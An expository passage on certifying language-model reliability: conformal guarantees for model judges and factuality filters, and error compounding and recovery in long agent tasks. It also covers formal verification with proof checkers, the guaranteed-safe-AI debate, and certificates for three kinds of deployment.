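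Certification can also apply to a model used as a judge. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that guarantees how often a model's choice among several responses will match a person's. Trusting the judge whenever it is confident works less well as the number of responses grows. With 20 candidate summaries, when two of one large model's confidence levels were compared, the higher level had the lower rate of agreement with people 34% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The method therefore makes a shortlist that probably contains the person's favourite, then picks one response from it or abstains. If each stage may fail 10% of the time, the combined guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The guarantee also relies on an assumption that the paper tests by experiment but does not prove.

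Agreement with people is not the same as being correct, because people misjudge answers too, as Zhou and colleagues found.

### Answers that are safe because they are empty

Conformal factuality counts an empty answer as a success, because it contains no false claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Its system answers questions from Wikipedia and other documents, searching up to three times and using the results of each search to plan the next. Rehman and Yeh tested two small models, each on three sets of 60 questions, with a 95% target. In all six tests, at least 95.8% of the filtered answers contained no unsupported claim.

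But between 49% and 90% of those answers were empty. On real search queries, only 9.7% of GPT-4o-mini's answers kept at least one claim, and 28% of those contained an unsupported claim. It did much better on trivia questions, where 48% of its answers kept at least one claim and 5% of those contained an unsupported claim.

In general, if α is the allowed failure rate and a is the share of answers that are not empty, the error rate among the non-empty answers can be as high as

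α / a

With α at 5% and a at 9.7%, that is 52%. Prediction sets have the same weakness when a system may decline to answer.

Small calibration sets caused part of the trouble in this experiment. With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, the rule takes the largest of the 30 safe thresholds, so a high-scoring false claim in one question can leave nearly every other answer empty. Rehman and Yeh also scored claims by their similarity to the question and the documents, which is a weak sign of whether a claim is true. Larger calibration sets and better scores would help. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a statement scored claims as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

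A firm can stop empty answers from counting as successes by certifying the error rate among non-empty answers, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do for classifiers. It would then need enough non-empty answers in its calibration set, and might find that no threshold meets the target. Cherian and colleagues instead fix how much text should be kept and report the resulting probability. Both approaches are less misleading than a 95% guarantee that is met mostly by returning empty answers.

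Deleting claims can also make an answer more dangerous. Suppose a model correctly writes that adults can take a drug twice a day, but that people with kidney disease should not take it. If the warning has a low score, the filter deletes it. Every remaining statement is true, so the answer counts as a success under the certificate, but a patient with kidney disease could be harmed. Measuring whether the answer still contains what the user needs would reveal the problem, but someone would have to decide what each user needs.

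### Tasks with a thousand steps

Many people now use language models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs, editing files and visiting websites. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To finish 95% of 1,000-step tasks without any error, an agent would need an error rate of about 0.005% per step. By the 3/p rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 58,000 error-free steps. Testing whole tasks takes about as much work, since 59 tasks without a failure would be enough. Testing whole tasks is better because the result holds even if errors within a task are related.

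An error need not ruin the task, however. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple model with three states. A run starts out clean, and at each step an error contaminates it with probability q. At each step after that, the agent repairs the damage with probability r, or the task fails for good with probability b. The share of errors that end in failure is therefore

b / (b + r)

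A better recovery rate can make up for a mediocre error rate. Suppose q is 0.1% and b is 5%. Without any repairs, a task of 1,000 steps fails about 62% of the time. If r is also 5%, half of the errors end in failure, and the task fails 39% of the time. If r is 45%, a tenth of them do, and the task fails 9% of the time.

Measured recovery has not always been that good. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, later corrected about 19% of its erroneous steps on two sets of tool-use tasks, according to a judge model that examined its runs. At that rate, the 63% in the example would fall only to about 56% if every uncorrected error spoiled the task.

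Errors can also lead to more errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for a GPT-4 agent whose code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that gap may arise because failed edits are more common on hard tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related effect called self-conditioning, in which a model is more likely to make mistakes when its input contains its own earlier ones.

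One way to improve recovery is to let the agent return to an earlier point and try again with what it has learned. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this by saving copies of the agent's notes and working environment, which raised success rates in the paper's tests. The method can restore files on a computer, but it can't undo a sent email or a bank transfer.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) goes further by splitting the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors at each step by a vote among several samples. Voting removes occasional errors but not consistent ones. The puzzle suits the method unusually well because every move has the same form and follows a known rule.

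GPT-6 Astra can finish some tasks that take a person a working week, so the best agents must already make errors rarely or recover from them often. An agent that completes half of its 1,000-step tasks makes an error it can't recover from on about 0.07% of steps. To complete 99% of them, it would have to cut that rate about seventyfold. Certifying a 99% success rate with 95% confidence would then take 299 tasks without a failure, and someone would have to judge whether each week's worth of work was right.

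### Certifying outputs instead of inputs

An agent can recover from an error only if something detects it. A reliable check on finished work would also remove the need to predict which inputs the model will get wrong.

For some tasks, checking an answer is far easier than finding one, so a monitor like Guérin and colleagues' perfect one can be useful without knowing the right answer beforehand. Multiplying two numbers shows whether they are the factors of a third, even if finding them took years. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. If a model writes 100 proofs and two are wrong, the checker rejects those two, however scattered they are, so the errors reduce only the answer rate.

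Formal verification does the same for software. An engineer writes a specification, an exact statement of what a program must or must not do, and a machine checks a proof that the program meets it for every input the specification covers. This has historically been very slow. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Language models are making formal software verification much cheaper. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which the model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Claude's reliability did not need to be certified, because the checker would reject a faulty proof whatever caused the fault.

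The proofs guarantee exactly what the specifications state. Proofs about one library for RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They do not show that the programs compute the right results, and they do not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs.

Specifications can also be wrong. Suppose an engineer specifies that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the engineer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. If a language model writes the specification as well as the program, a person has to check that the specification states what the user wanted, because the proof checker cannot. Still, reading one specification carefully takes much less work than checking thousands of outputs, and the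 proof covers every input the specification describes.

Much of what people ask of language models has no formal specification. Nobody has written a rule that defines a fair summary or a good diagnosis, for example. A program can check that a quotation appears word for word in a document, but not that the quotation supports the argument around it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this approach to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their proposal combines a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are unacceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The verifier may provide a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

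For a system that sets the dose on an insulin pump, the world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with generous margins for what doctors do not know. The specification would require blood sugar to stay above a dangerous level, and the verifier would reject any dose that could break this rule in the model. A language model could propose the doses, and it would not matter which cases it got wrong as long as the verifier checked every dose. Aviation's backup controllers rely on a similar division of labour.

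Critics doubt that the approach extends much further. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model it starts from. Nobody has a model of the human body, let alone of a society, accurate enough to support a strong guarantee about what an advanced AI system would do to either. Even in the simple setting of collision avoidance, the correct proofs about the networks did not rule out collisions.

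Dalrymple and colleagues reply in part that the world model has to cover only the effects that matter for the specification, in as much detail as the use requires, and can use worst-case assumptions where knowledge is uncertain. This works well for the pump, which affects the world through one number. Worst-case assumptions are much less useful for an assistant that writes to people. A cautious model of how readers might react to a paragraph of medical advice would have to include the possibility that someone misunderstands it, so a verifier using worst-case assumptions would reject nearly everything.

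The project with 123 libraries shows that language models can now do much of the proving, which used to take the most effort. This does not settle the disagreement, because people who understand the pump and the patient still have to decide what to prove and whether the world model is accurate.

### Three deployments compared

A firm can supply more of a certificate for some tasks than for others. The table compares a system that sends each document to one of 20 departments, one that answers employees' questions from a fixed set of company documents, and a general assistant.

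| Part of the certificate | Document routing | Questions about fixed documents | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of inputs | The firm's own post | Employees' questions | Only past traffic |
| Membership test | Confidence, with a check for unfamiliar documents | Confidence, and whether the documents contain support | None that covers all uses |
| Rule for correctness | The right department | Support in the documents, as judged by reviewers | Varies by request and user |
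| Bound on the error rate | Yes, overall and for large departments | Yes, among non-empty answers | Only an average, according to a stated judge |
| Response to change | Recalibrate on recent cases | Recalibrate when documents or questions change | Repeated sampling, always after the fact |

A firm can supply everything needed to certify document routing. Staff usually find out when a document has gone to the wrong department, so labels are easy to collect. Certifying an error rate below 1% takes 299 routed documents without an error, or 5,980 to certify each of 20 departments separately. The firm has to keep the model fixed and regularly check a sample of documents. If the routing errors are scattered, the certificate still holds for the average error rate, but a particular form may go to the wrong place every time.

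Question answering from fixed documents is easier to certify than open conversation. Chen and colleagues found that supplying the right page helped models of every size. With that help, a model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on biographies of little-known people. But their experiments assumed that the system always finds the right page, so a firm would have to test the search and the model together. At five minutes per answer, reviewing 299 answers would take about 25 hours. The certificate would cover whether the documents support an answer. The firm would have to check separately that the documents are right and that the filter has not removed an important exception.

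The provider of a general assistant could draw 3,000 conversations at random from last month's traffic and have experts look for serious errors. If they found them in 30 conversations, the provider could state with 95% confidence that the rate of serious errors in that month's traffic, by those experts' standards, was below about 1.4%. That would be useful for comparing two versions of the assistant. A nurse who wants to know whether to trust an answer about a dose would learn very little from it, because the sample may contain only a few such questions.

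The same assistant can still contain smaller systems that have their own certificates. It might pass arithmetic to a calculator, run a proof checker on code that has a specification, and send company policy questions to the system that answers from fixed documents. Each certificate would cover only the requests that reach the right component, so the provider would also have to certify how the assistant routes requests. This is a version of the document-routing problem in which users can ask for anything.
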